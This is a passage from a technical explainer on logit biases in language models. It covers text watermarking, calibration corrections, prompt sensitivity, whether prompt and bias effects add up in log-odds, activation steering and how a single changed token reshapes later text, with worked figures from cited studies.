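The formula for p′ also holds for a group of tokens with the same bias, if p is the group's total probability. Suppose many continuations are plausible and the green tokens have a combined probability of 50%. A bias of 2 raises this green share to 88%. Now suppose one token has a probability of 99%, as "Obama" might after "Barack". If that token is green, the bias raises the green share from about 99.5% to 99.9%. If it is red, the green share rises from about 0.5% to 3.6%. The average of the two cases is 51.8%, barely above the 50% average without the bias.

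This difference strongly affects how much text a detector needs. Kirchenbauer and colleagues count a text as watermarked if its number of green tokens is at least four standard deviations above chance. At a green share of 88%, a text reaches this level after about 28 tokens on average, while at 51.8% it takes about 13,000.

In their test, they used prompts from news-like web pages and had OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, write 200 tokens for each. On average, 159.5 of the 200 tokens were green, and the detector recognised 98.4% of the texts. All the texts it missed were in the quarter with the lowest spike entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Many of these were copies or near copies of memorised human writing, in which each token largely determines the next.

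In *SSG*, Gu, Du and Grundy (2026) compared different kinds of text using a newer model, Llama 3 8B, with a bias of 2 and a green list containing half the vocabulary. The table gives the share of texts that the detector flagged at a threshold meant to allow 1% false positives.

| Task | No watermark | Random lists | Balanced lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (Python code) | 8.5% | 13.4% | 14.0% |
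| MBPP (Python code) | 13.6% | 21.1% | 85.5% |
| GSM8K (maths problems) | 5.3% | 63.6% | 89.4% |
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 0% | 72% | 98% |
| C4 (web text) | 3% | 81% | 93% |

With ordinary random lists, the detector flagged most of the news and web texts but few of the programs. On HumanEval it also flagged 8.5% of unwatermarked answers, so the watermark raised the rate by only about five percentage points. Some of the difference between tasks may come from length, because longer texts give the detector more tokens to count.

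The last column is a better test of the formula because only the green list's starting probability changes, while the task, model and bias stay the same. Gu and colleagues sorted the most likely tokens by logit, paired neighbours and made one token in each pair green. If the top token has a probability of 60%, the green list's starting probability must be between 20% and 80%, where a bias of 2 has a large effect. If the top token has a probability of 99%, the range is 0.5% to 99.5%, so pairing hardly helps.

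Balancing the lists raised detection on MBPP from 21.1% to 85.5% without increasing the bias. On HumanEval, detection barely improved at the same threshold, but it rose from 22.6% to 49.4% at a threshold meant to allow 5% false positives.

The balanced version also gives an idea of how much the prompt affects token rankings. To recreate the balanced lists, the detector has to rank the tokens as the model did, which requires the original prompt. When Gu and colleagues gave it a generic prompt for the same kind of task, detection fell from 85.5% to 60.8% on MBPP and from 89.4% to 71.2% on GSM8K. The generic prompt changed the ranking enough to put some tokens on the wrong list. Random lists avoid this problem because they don't depend on the model's logits.

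Other watermarks show the same dependence on context. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) reports that, across several designs, the expected share of green tokens has a strong positive correlation with the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. *A Linguistics-Aware LLM Watermarking via Syntactic Predictability* (2025) notes that a constant bias is often too weak to change a sharply peaked distribution. One of the methods it reviews, SWEET, applies the watermark only at steps where the entropy is above a threshold.

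### Corrections that fit only one prompt

A bias can also have the wrong sign for a new prompt. This matters most when a developer uses the bias to correct a model's preference for certain answers. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found such a preference in GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. In *Calibrate Before Use*, they gave it two labelled film reviews and then asked it to label "N/A" as Positive or Negative. A model with no preference would give each label a probability of 50%, but GPT-3 gave Positive 61.8%.

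Their remedy, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by the probability that label receives for such content-free inputs. Dividing a probability by a constant is the same as subtracting the constant's logarithm from the logit, so contextual calibration applies a logit bias to the labels. In this example, it lowers the logit of Positive relative to that of Negative by ln(61.8/38.2), or 0.48. If GPT-3 gave a review a 55% chance of being positive, calibration would lower that to 43% and change the predicted label to Negative.

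This bias is specific to one prompt. Zhao and colleagues found that the error changes with the labelled examples, their order and the format. For one set of four examples, changing only the order moved the accuracy of a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 54.3% to 93.4%. When the prompt had three positive examples followed by a negative one, the model labelled nearly 90% of the test reviews as negative, although half were positive. That prompt needs a correction in favour of Positive, so the bias of −0.48 from the other prompt would make its error worse.

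The content-free input can also skew the correction. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of a task in which the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. If both are "N/A", the model may favour a match because the texts are identical, and the correction will then penalise real matches.

In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) avoided this problem by calibrating on real questions. They averaged the log-probability of each answer option over a small set of questions in which each option was correct equally often, then subtracted these averages from the options' log-probabilities on all other questions. For a given prompt format, the correction is therefore a fixed logit bias on the answer tokens. Under the prompt it came from, it raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 59.0% to 87.9% on one set of yes-or-no reading questions. Contextual calibration raised accuracy on that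 set to only 70.8%, and lowered the same model's accuracy on four-choice questions by 9.5 to 14 points.

Bhatt and Ivanova then tested whether a correction fitted to one prompt format works with another on the same model and dataset. The formats were the question alone, the question after a one-line instruction, and the question after an instruction and two worked examples. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the reduction in answer bias that a correction fitted to the new format would have achieved. Only 65 of 624 transfers (10.4%) succeeded, the same rate as for transfers between different models of the same family.

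This criterion is strict, especially if there was little to gain. Even the successful transfers improved accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points on average. But the average over all 624 transfers also showed no clear benefit, with practically no change in accuracy and slightly more answer bias than without any correction. This is the closest available test of one fixed logit bias under several prompts, though it covers only single-token answers.

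### How far a rewording moves the starting point

The prompts in that test differed in how much help they gave, but rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can also matter. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) compared prompts with the same meaning on multiple-choice questions. For Qwen1.5 4B on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, switching between such prompts changed the log-probability of the correct answer's token by 2.49 on average, which multiplies or divides its probability by about 12.

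A bias of 2 can raise a token's log-probability by at most 2, so in this case the wording had a larger effect than the bias could have had. It also changes what a bias does. Take a token that starts at 2% and suppose that a rewording multiplies or divides its probability by 12:

| Prompt | Starting probability | With a bias of 2 | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded, token less likely | 0.17% | 1.2% | 1 |
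| Original | 2% | 13.1% | 11 |
| Reworded, token more likely | 24% | 70% | 46 |

Liu and Chu tested 11 models with at most 4 billion parameters, some of them several years old, so larger models may be less sensitive to changes in the prompt. Some of their prompt templates end with "Answer:", which makes a letter such as "B" the natural next token. Others end with the list of options, after which a model may well begin with another word. A bias on "B" would behave very differently under these two prompts, even though a person would treat them as equivalent.

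Liu and Chu also measured how much of the variation in the logits came from the template and how much from the question. The template accounted for more in all the models except two versions of GPT-2. A developer who tests a bias on many questions but only one template may therefore miss the larger source of variation.

### Recomputing the correction for each input

One way around the problem is to compute a new correction for every input. Xia (2025), in *Beyond Hidden-Layer Manipulation*, tested two such methods, Static and Dynamic, for reducing stereotypes. Static runs the model with and without a passage that encourages a stereotype, then subtracts γ times the difference between the two sets of logits, so its correction varies with the input despite its name. Dynamic does the same but weights each token's difference by how closely the token relates to the passage, so it mostly leaves unrelated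 tokens alone.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on StereoSet, where the model chooses between a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an unrelated answer.

| Setting | Stereotypical | Anti-stereotypical | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the passage, no correction | 61.5% | 36.5% | 1.7% |
| Static, γ = 1 | 31.7% | 58.3% | 9.6% |
| Static, γ = 1.5 | 20.1% | 63.3% | 15.1% |
| Dynamic, γ = 5 | 23.4% | 68.4% | 7.6% |
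| Dynamic, γ = 10 | 18.8% | 64.6% | 15.5% |
| Without the passage | 18.5% | 77.3% | 4.2% |

Xia concludes that Dynamic is the better method, but the advantage of selecting tokens is limited to moderate strengths. At γ = 5, Dynamic produces half as many unrelated answers as Static at γ = 1.5, with only slightly more stereotypes. At γ = 10, its results are almost the same as those of Static at γ = 1.5.

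At γ = 1, Static subtracts the whole difference, which should give exactly the logits the model produces without the passage. But the model gave stereotypical answers 31.7% of the time, compared with 18.5% when the passage was absent. Both methods choose only among the 20 most likely tokens under the original prompt, but this should rarely matter when there are just three possible answers. Xia does not explain the gap, so small differences between the methods may not mean much.

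Both methods adapt to the input, but each applies the same strength to every input. If that strength is too high, the model gives irrelevant answers instead of stereotyped ones. Deleting the passage from the prompt worked better than either correction, but that is only an option if the model doesn't need the passage for anything else.

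## Whether the effects of a prompt and a logit bias add up

Whether a prompt and a logit bias are additive, meaning that their combined effect equals the sum of their separate effects, depends on the scale of measurement. Their effects on a single token always add up exactly when measured in log-odds. Their effects on its probability may not add up, because the prompt changes the token's starting probability, which determines how much the bias can change it. Effects on a score for the finished text may not add up either.

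### The two-by-two test

A test of additivity needs four conditions: neither intervention, the prompt alone, the bias alone, and both. ("Neither" means an ordinary baseline prompt, since the model has to read something.) If Y is the outcome, the interaction term is

I = Y(both) − Y(prompt only) − Y(bias only) + Y(neither).

If I is zero, the effects add up. A positive I means the prompt and the logit bias together do more than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative I means they do less.

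Y can be a token's log-odds at one step, its probability at that step, or a score for whole texts, such as the share that a judge rates as polite. Take a token that starts at a probability of 0.02, a prompt that raises it to 0.30, and a bias of 2. (The probabilities without the bias are invented.)

| Condition | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.020 | −3.89 |
| Prompt only | 0.300 | −0.85 |
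| Bias only | 0.131 | −1.89 |
| Both | 0.760 | 1.15 |

In log-odds, the prompt adds 3.04, the bias adds 2, and the two together add 5.04, so the interaction is zero. In probability, the prompt adds 0.280 and the bias adds 0.111. Adding both to the starting probability of 0.020 would give 0.411, but the actual probability with both is 0.760, so the interaction is 0.349.

The sign of the interaction in probability depends on the token's starting probability. The prompt in the table multiplies the token's odds by 21. If the token starts at 0.30 instead, a prompt with the same effect on the odds raises it to 0.90, the bias alone raises it to 0.760, and both together raise it to 0.985. Adding the separate gains would predict 1.36, which is impossible for a probability, and the interaction is now −0.375. A finding that a prompt and a bias reinforce each other, or that combining them gives diminishing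 returns, may therefore reflect only the token's starting probability.

Scores for whole texts also often have arbitrary units. If a judge rates politeness from 1 to 10, the step from 3 to 4 may be smaller than the step from 8 to 9, and stretching one end of the scale can create or remove an interaction. However, stretching can't remove an interaction in which a bias raises the score under one prompt and lowers it under another.

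Even under a single prompt, a score may not rise steadily with the bias. When An and colleagues used a bias to steer texts towards a reading level, accuracy peaked at a bias strength of 1.5 and then fell, although a larger bias always raises the log-odds of the boosted tokens as a group.

### What the arithmetic guarantees

The log-odds interaction in the table is zero because a bias of b shifts a token's log-odds by b (or by b/T at temperature T) whatever the prompt does to the logits. If an experiment found a nonzero interaction, the cause would be a software bug or an extra sampling step, such as a filter that removes unlikely tokens.

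Even at a single step, this guarantee covers only the token that receives the bias. Suppose the boosted token starts at 2% under the baseline prompt and 30% under the second prompt, while another token starts at 10% under both. The bias lowers that other token's log-odds by 0.13 under the baseline prompt and by 1.14 under the second, so its interaction is about −1.

The guarantee also fails for a group of tokens with different biases. Suppose a developer gives " microwave" a bias of 5 and " oven" a bias of 3, and wants to know how often the model names either appliance. Under one prompt, " microwave" has a probability of 9% and " oven" 1%. Under another, " microwave" has 1% and " oven" 9%. The biases raise the log-odds of naming an appliance by 4.9 under the first prompt and by 3.5 under the second.

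Averaging over a whole text can break additivity even when the bias and the prompt add up exactly at every step. Suppose a token has a probability of 2% at every step under the baseline prompt. The other prompt raises it to 60% at half of the steps and lowers it to almost zero at the rest, for an average of 30%. A bias of 2 raises the 60% to 91.7% and leaves the near-zero steps almost unchanged, so the average rises to 45.9% instead of the 76.0% in the table. This gives an interaction of −1.3 in the log-odds of the average.

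In logarithms, the earlier formula for the probability of a complete text y under a fixed bias is

ln p_b(y | x) = ln p(y | x) + Σ_t b(y_t) − Σ_t ln n_t(x),

where n_t(x) is the normalising factor at step t, the average of e^(b(v)) over possible next tokens v, weighted by their original probabilities. The sum of the biases is the same under any prompt. The normalising factors are not, so the interaction between a prompt x₁ and a baseline x₀ is

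I = Σ_t [ln n_t(x₀) − ln n_t(x₁)].

For a bias of 2 on one token, ln n_t is 0.12 when the token's probability is 0.02 and 1.07 when it is 0.30. A step like the one in the table therefore contributes −0.95 to the interaction, and 20 such steps contribute −19. If the prompt makes the boosted token more likely throughout the text, every term has the same sign, so the interaction grows in magnitude as the text gets longer.

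These calculations compare the same text under both prompts. When the model writes freely, the bias also changes which tokens it reads at later steps. The step-by-step formula for KL divergence that Cohen and colleagues use in their derivation accounts for this. It adds up the biased model's divergence from the original at each step and averages the total over the texts that the biased model writes, which depend on both the prompt and the bias.

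### Examples as evidence

No formula gives the size of a prompt's own effect on the log-odds, so it has to be measured experimentally. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) measured how examples in a prompt combine with activation steering.

Their theory treats the model as if it were estimating which of two descriptions fits the situation, such as "I am answering as this persona" (c) and "I am not" (c′). Bayes' rule then gives

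ln[p(c | x)/p(c′ | x)] = ln[p(c)/p(c′)] + ln[p(x | c)/p(x | c′)].

The first term on the right is the prior log-odds, the model's leaning before it reads any examples. The second is the evidence from the examples x. Bigelow and colleagues propose that steering shifts the prior by an amount proportional to its strength m, while N examples add evidence that grows more slowly than N. Their final model is

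log-odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α),

where a, b, γ and α are constants fitted to the data. The formula has no term that combines m with N, so it assumes that steering and examples add up in log-odds.

To test it, Bigelow and colleagues used five questionnaires of 1,000 questions each, which ask the model whether a given statement is something it would say. Each questionnaire describes a persona, such as a narcissist or someone who believes that life has no meaning. The prompt contained up to 128 questions already answered as the persona would. They built the steering vector as Shafran and Geva did, from a difference in average activations, and measured the probability that the model's next answer, Yes or No, matched the persona.

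The formula, fitted to some steering strengths, predicted the results for others. The average correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 70B, and 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B. It was lower, at 0.87, for traits that the model already tends to express, such as an interest in science.

The formula also predicts abrupt changes in behaviour. The table shows this with invented constants: b = −6, γ = 1, α = 0.5 and a steering term a·m of 2.

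| Examples in the prompt | Persona answers without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 12% |
| 16 | 12% | 50% |
| 36 | 50% | 88% |
| 64 | 88% | 98% |

The steering adds 2 to the log-odds in every row. With no examples this makes almost no visible difference, but with 16 or 36 examples it raises the share of persona answers by 38 percentage points. It also lowers the number of examples needed to reach 50% from 36 to 16. In general, this crossover point is

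N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α)).

Predicted and measured crossover points correlated at 0.97 in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma, and at 0.91 in Qwen. The log-odds change smoothly, but the probability changes abruptly near the crossover, so a developer who tests only a few settings far from it could conclude that neither the examples nor the steering has much effect.

These correlations are strong evidence for the S-shaped curve and somewhat weaker evidence for exact additivity. With many examples, nearly all answers match the persona at every steering strength, so a formula with a modest interaction could also fit well. A sharper test would add a term for m·N^(1−α) and check whether predictions improve. The labels "prior" and "evidence" are also less informative than they seem, because a constant added to the log-odds could equally be evidence of a fixed strength. The data can test whether that constant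 stays the same as the number of examples grows.

Bigelow and colleagues found the additive pattern only for steering strengths between −3 and 3 on some questionnaires and between −1.5 and 1.5 on others. Beyond a certain strength, answers matched the persona only about half the time, even with many examples. Steering usually worked only in one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect in one small model, Phi-4 Mini. The formula fits averages over many questions better than it fits individual answers.

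### From steering to logit biases

Steering at the very end of the network is almost the same as a fixed logit bias. A transformer computes its logits by multiplying its final internal state h by a matrix W, so z = W·h. Adding m times a vector d to the final state gives

W·(h + m·d) = z + m·W·d.

The list m·W·d is the same under every prompt, so it is a fixed logit bias. If the software adds the vector slightly earlier, before the network's last normalisation step, the bias varies somewhat with context because that step rescales the state.

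Steering of this kind shifts the log-ratio of Yes to No by the same amount under every prompt, so no experiment is needed to establish additivity. But it could not have produced the results on the questionnaires. In half of the questions the persona's answer is Yes, and in the other half it is No. A fixed push towards Yes helps on one half and hurts on the other:

| Persona answers before the push | After a push of 2 towards Yes |
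|---|---|
| 12% | 26% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 88% | 74% |

These figures assume that the model starts with the same log-odds of matching the persona on both kinds of question. The push moves the average towards 50%, whether it starts above or below. This could also explain the results at extreme steering strengths, since a model that answers Yes to everything matches the persona exactly half the time.

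Steering raised the share of persona answers from a low level to nearly 100%, so the later layers must have turned the same vector into a push towards Yes on some questions and towards No on others. The steering therefore adjusted the logits differently depending on the context. The finding that its effect adds to that of examples is evidence about how these models work, but it does not show that a fixed logit bias could produce the same behaviour, let alone that the bias's effect on that behaviour would add to a prompt's.

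The crossover formula does apply when the desired answer is always the same token. Suppose a prompt includes examples that teach a model to answer "Unclear" to a vague question. If the log-odds of "Unclear" rise with the number of examples, a bias of 2 on that token reduces the number needed for its probability to reach 50%. For any single question, the bias simply adds 2 to the log-odds, but the effects are only approximately additive when averaged over many questions.

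Additivity also doesn't mean that prompts and steering work the same way. Heyman and Vandeputte conclude that popular steering methods do not reproduce how prompts change a model's activations. Their own method came closer, but prompting still did better on IFEval, a benchmark that uses software to check whether a model followed detailed instructions.

### Building one prompt's effect from others

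Steering and biases add something to the model's computation, whereas a prompt changes the whole computation. Even so, the logits that different prompts produce are approximately linear combinations of one another. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) arranges logits in a large table. Each row is a prompt, and each column is a possible continuation paired with a possible next token. The entry is that token's logit given the prompt and continuation, minus the average logit at that step. With enough columns, a row contains everything needed to generate text from its prompt.

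The rank of such a table is the smallest number of rows needed to write all the others as weighted sums. Golowich and colleagues built tables using up to 10,000 Wikipedia fragments as prompts and up to 10,000 more as continuations. They calculated each table's singular values, which measure how much each extra dimension contributes, and found that, ordered from largest to smallest, the values fall as a power of their position. For OLMo 7B, an open model, the exponent was about 0.54.

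If the exponent is above 0.5, a fixed number of dimensions is enough for a given accuracy however large the table becomes, while below 0.5 the number needed grows with the table. An untrained version of the smaller OLMo 1B had an exponent of about 0.37, so training creates this structure.

Golowich and colleagues used it to generate text from a target prompt without showing the model that prompt during generation. Their method, LinGen, has three steps:

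1. Find weights with which the rows of other prompts add up approximately to the target's row. This requires the target's logits for a set of sample continuations.
2. Run the model on each of the other prompts followed by the text so far, and add up the resulting logits with those weights.
3. Sample a token from the result as usual and return to step 2.

The test used five continuations of 15 tokens each for 50 target prompts, generated with OLMo 1B. LinGen's predictions were closer to the real model's than those of an earlier training checkpoint or of the same model with a shortened context. This held even when the other prompts were nonsense made of shuffled tokens, although the errors were generally larger.

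When Golowich and colleagues chose the weights using only the first token of the continuation, the method predicted that token well but later ones much worse. This result bears more directly on additivity because it shows that a combination of prompts that gives the right logits at one step can give the wrong ones as soon as the text continues.

If the effects of instructions in a prompt added up, a table of logits with one row per prompt would have a low rank. Suppose a developer can include or leave out each of ten instructions, which makes 1,024 possible prompts. If each instruction always changed the logits by the same amounts, the developer could reconstruct the whole table from 11 rows, one for the baseline and one for each instruction alone.

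But a low rank does not imply additivity. If two instructions have no effect separately and a large effect together, the four rows of the two-by-two test have a rank of at most 2, yet the interaction is large. LinGen fits new weights for each target, and these can be any numbers, including fractions and negative numbers. Additivity would require the row for both instructions to equal the sum of the rows for each alone, minus the baseline row. In one measurement, described in a later section, the combined effect of two prompt changes was only 0.77 times the sum of their separate effects.

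A fixed logit bias adds the same list of numbers after every prompt and every continuation, so it raises the table's rank by at most one. The effects of the bias and the prompt add up exactly in every column, but they still interact in the probabilities of whole texts because of the normalising factors.

The approximation is also rough. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), measured the average error in the logits of OLMo 2 1B and found that it fell roughly as the rank to the power −0.1. At that rate, going from 5 dimensions to 500 reduces the error by only 37%, and halving it takes about 1,000 times as many dimensions. Such errors could easily hide interactions between prompts.

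### Experiments that cross prompts with decoding settings

No published study seems to have run the full two-by-two test with a fixed logit bias on open-ended text. The closest experiments combine different prompts with different temperatures. Temperature divides the logits instead of adding to them, so a prompt that raises the log-ratio of one token to another by 3 at a temperature of 1 raises it by only 1.5 at a temperature of 2. A fixed bias would not change the prompt's effect on that log-ratio. These experiments can show how scores for whole texts behave, but they are only indirect evidence about biases.

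The clearest example comes from *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025), which compares plain instructions with the same instructions in a chat template, a set of markers that label the user's text and the start of the model's reply. The paper measures diversity by having models answer each prompt ten times and calculating how much the answers differ in meaning. For one set of short stories at a temperature of 1, Llama 3 8B Instruct had a diversity score of 0.38 with the plain instruction and 0.19 with the template.

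They then varied the temperature under both kinds of prompt. Higher temperatures made the answers more diverse in both cases, but the increase was much smaller with the template. The effects of prompt format and temperature on diversity are therefore not additive.

The arithmetic of temperature doesn't require the template to have the smaller gain. Suppose a model chooses between two story ideas in a single step. The table shows the chance that two stories use different ideas.

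| Probability of the likelier idea at temperature 1 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 42% | 46% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 22% |
| 99.9% | 0.2% | 2.0% |

The gain is largest in the middle row, so a template that made the model moderately more certain would have increased the effect of temperature. We would expect a smaller gain if the template made the model almost certain at the steps that matter. Yun and colleagues also found that the entropy of the next-token probabilities over 50 steps was consistently lower with chat-style prompts, which fits this explanation.

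Plain instructions produced more diverse answers, but when a reward model picked the best of several answers to general questions, answers written with the template won more often. A developer who scored the same texts for quality instead of diversity might therefore find a different interaction.

In *Clash of Languages* (2026), temperature hardly changed the pattern of prompt effects. The paper compares the political leaning of models' answers across prompting languages and 14 topics. When the researchers repeated the measurements at temperature 0, the grid of languages and topics had a correlation of 0.967 with the original. Each cell averages answers to ten differently worded prompts, so random sampling added little variation to begin with. But a correlation only compares patterns, so it would have been just as high if temperature 0 had doubled every difference between languages, which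 would be a large interaction.

*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) varied the number of examples, the wording, the template and the temperature on standard benchmarks, and analysed the scores with and without interactions between these factors. The number of examples and the wording had statistically significant effects on some benchmarks, but the effect sizes were below 0.005. Changing either one alone is therefore unlikely to help much in practice. Small average effects don't rule out an interaction, though. A higher temperature could help under one wording and hurt under another, and the two effects would cancel in the average.

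Other experiments leave out one of the necessary conditions. *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data* (2026) had models generate artificial survey respondents. It tested the original prompt at temperatures of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, but tested a version without the sentence about preserving individual variation only at a temperature of 1. Even with 73,920 requests in total, this design can't show whether the sentence matters more at one temperature than at another.

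*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a prompt that asks a model for several responses together with their probabilities. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as with direct prompting. A summary of the paper calls the method "orthogonal to temperature". This means at least that developers can use both, but it doesn't establish that the gains in diversity from the prompt and from temperature add up.

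*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) later tested the method in a complete two-by-two comparison of scored texts, although both factors were changes to the prompt. It measured how many of the possible answers to simple questions a model covered when it could give up to 100. One factor was whether the instructions asked for the answers alone or with probabilities, and the other was whether they were in an ordinary prompt or a system prompt.

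| Prompt | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, answers only | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| Ordinary, with probabilities | 93.8% | 87.2% |
| System, answers only | 83.0% | 76.3% |
| System, with probabilities | 89.3% | 77.6% |

The interaction is 4.9 percentage points for Llama and 6.9 for GPT-4o. In Llama, asking for probabilities raised coverage with both prompts, and part of the interaction may arise because coverage with the ordinary prompt was closer to 100%. In GPT-4o, asking for probabilities lowered coverage with the ordinary prompt and raised it slightly with the system prompt. If that small rise is more than noise, no change of scale could remove the interaction.

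The missing experiment on logit biases would be easy to run on an open-weight model. A researcher could take the recipe site's boost to " microwave", generate texts under several prompts with and without it, and record how often the word appears and how well the recipes meet the request. Measuring an interaction requires more texts than comparing two conditions, because the estimate combines the random errors of four conditions. For an outcome that occurs in about half of the texts, the standard error of the interaction is 1/√n with n texts per condition, so a standard error of 2.5 percentage points requires 1,600 texts per condition, or 6,400 in total. The researcher should also test several wordings of each prompt, since an interaction found with one wording could disappear with another.

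## How one changed token alters the rest of the text

By changing a single token, a logit bias can alter everything the model writes afterwards:

1. The software adds the bias to a token's logit, which changes how likely it is to pick that token.
2. The software picks a token. If it would have picked the same one without the bias, the rest of the text stays the same.
3. If the bias changed the choice, a different token joins the context.
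4. At every later step, the network reads that token along with the prompt, so the token can change all the later logits, much as an extra word in the prompt would.

Even if the bias is switched off after the second step, the changed token will still influence the model's predictions for as long as it stays in the context.

A short formula gives the size of the effect. Let A be any property of the finished text, such as being a story, and suppose the software biases token v at one step only. The probability of A then changes by

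[p′(v) − p(v)] · [P(A | v) − P(A | not v)].

The first bracket is the change in the token's probability, which depends on its starting probability. The second is the token's influence, or how much more likely A is after v than after the alternatives. The bias can't change this influence because it keeps the other tokens' relative probabilities the same. The bias therefore has a large effect on the text only if it substantially changes the token's probability and the token has a large influence.

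### A story or a report

Suppose a prompt leaves a 90% chance that the model writes a report and a 10% chance that it writes a story. Half of all stories begin with "Once", but only one report in a thousand does ("Once the samples had dried, …"). A developer adds a bias of 4 to "Once" at the first step only. The table compares this prompt with a stricter one that leaves only a 0.1% chance of a story. (All the starting probabilities are invented.)

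| | 10% chance of a story | 0.1% chance of a story |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that begin with "Once", no bias | 5.1% | 0.15% |
| Texts that begin with "Once", bias of 4 | 74.5% | 7.6% |
| Stories among texts that begin with "Once" | 98% | 33% |
| All stories, bias of 4 | 75% | 2.6% |

The stricter prompt weakens the effect of the bias in two ways. It makes "Once" rarer, so the same bias raises its probability by less. It also makes "Once" a weaker sign of a story, because most texts that begin with the word are now reports. A larger bias can offset the rarity but not the weaker link to stories. Even if the software always picked "Once", only 33% of the texts would be stories.

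In log-odds, however, the bias has the same effect under both prompts. It multiplies the odds of a story by

(0.5·e⁴ + 0.5) / (0.001·e⁴ + 0.999) = 26.4,

which adds 3.27 to the log-odds. The effects of the prompt and the bias on the whole text are exactly additive here because the bias acts at only one step and the prompts differ only in how likely they make each genre. A prompt that also changed how stories begin, for example by asking for one that opens with dialogue, would break the additivity. However large the bias, it can't multiply the odds by more than 0.5/0.001 = 500, which is how strongly "Once" points to a story.

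A fixed bias would also raise the probability of "Once" at every later step, so a developer who wants to influence only the opening needs a logits processor that stops applying the bias after the first token.

### Tokens that decide what follows

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting* (Wang and Zhou, 2024) shows how much a first token can matter. Wang and Zhou gave models a question followed by "A:", without asking for reasoning, and forced each of the ten most likely first tokens in turn. Every later token was the model's most likely one. One question asked for the price of 16 glasses. With the most likely first token, Google's PaLM-2 Large immediately gave the wrong answer, $60. With the tenth most likely, "We", it worked through the calculation and reached the correct answer, $64.

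Most of the other openings did not help with that question, so the method needs a way to choose among the ten answers. Wang and Zhou chose the answer in which the model was most confident, measured by the gap in probability between the top two candidates for each answer token. This raised PaLM-2 Large's accuracy on the GSM8K word problems from 34.8% to 63.2%, close to the 67.8% of a version trained to follow instructions.

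The method of choosing among the ten texts mattered as much as their different openings. On the first 100 problems, picking the most probable text gave an accuracy of 37%, below the 44% of ordinary greedy selection, while picking the most confident answer gave 72%. The experiment therefore shows that changing the first token can change the answer, but not that a bias on "We" would produce the same gain.

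The timing of a change also matters. In one of Wang and Zhou's examples, once the model had started its answer with a wrong number, trying other tokens at later steps was much less likely to correct the answer. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern with activation steering. Steering Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at the first step changed its most likely opening from symbols and numbers to "Let", which often begins an explanation. Steering at a later step had less effect. But this is indirect evidence about logit biases, because later steps can also use the altered internal state, so some of the effect may not come from the chosen token.

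Decisive tokens can also occur in the middle of a text. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues looked for them in GPT-3.5's answers. At each position, they tried every alternative token with a probability of at least 5% and had the model finish the text 30 times. In one case, the model had to name an actress born on a certain date. The correct name, Robin Tunney, was the most likely final answer until the model wrote "Mia" where it could have written "Robin". After that, the likely answers narrowed to Mia Sara, which was wrong.

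Such abrupt changes were much more common in some tasks than in others. They appeared in 63% of answers to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, 43% of answers to general knowledge questions and 27% of answers to GSM8K problems, but in only 7% of short stories. Each task had only about 30 texts, so 7% is about two stories. The stories also had to end with one of two given sentences, and the test recorded only which ending was used, so it could not detect changes in plot or style.

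Bigelow and colleagues also weighted each completion by its probability. A few very probable completions can dominate a set of 30, which may make some of the changes look more abrupt than they are.

This method uses about a million tokens per answer, so later work has looked for signs of a decisive token that take less computation to find. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) used the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. In written reasoning, only a minority of tokens have high entropy, and they typically link one part of an argument to the next. On competition maths problems, raising the temperature at these tokens gave much better results than raising it at the other tokens, where the change could lead to nonsense.

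High entropy only shows that a token is easy to change. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a position where the model's probability is split between "company" and "company's", a choice that makes no difference to the argument. It uses entropy only to find candidates, then swaps tokens and generates continuations to see which swaps matter. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that most tokens involved in planning a solution have high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens are involved in planning. A developer who biased tokens only because they had high entropy would mostly change the phrasing.

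### Suppressing and inserting "Wait"

Reasoning models often write "Wait" or "Hmm" before they check a result or try another approach. These words are a good test of how much a local change affects the whole answer, because researchers can suppress or insert them and measure the answer's length and accuracy.

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, measured the feedback in a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They inserted "wait" once into each of 100 answers that did not contain it. Over the next 20 positions, the probability of another "wait" rose about a hundredfold. This increase alone doesn't show that repetition is common, since the starting probability could have been tiny, but 96% of the model's ordinary answers contained the word more than once. Suppressing one "wait" should therefore also make later ones less likely.

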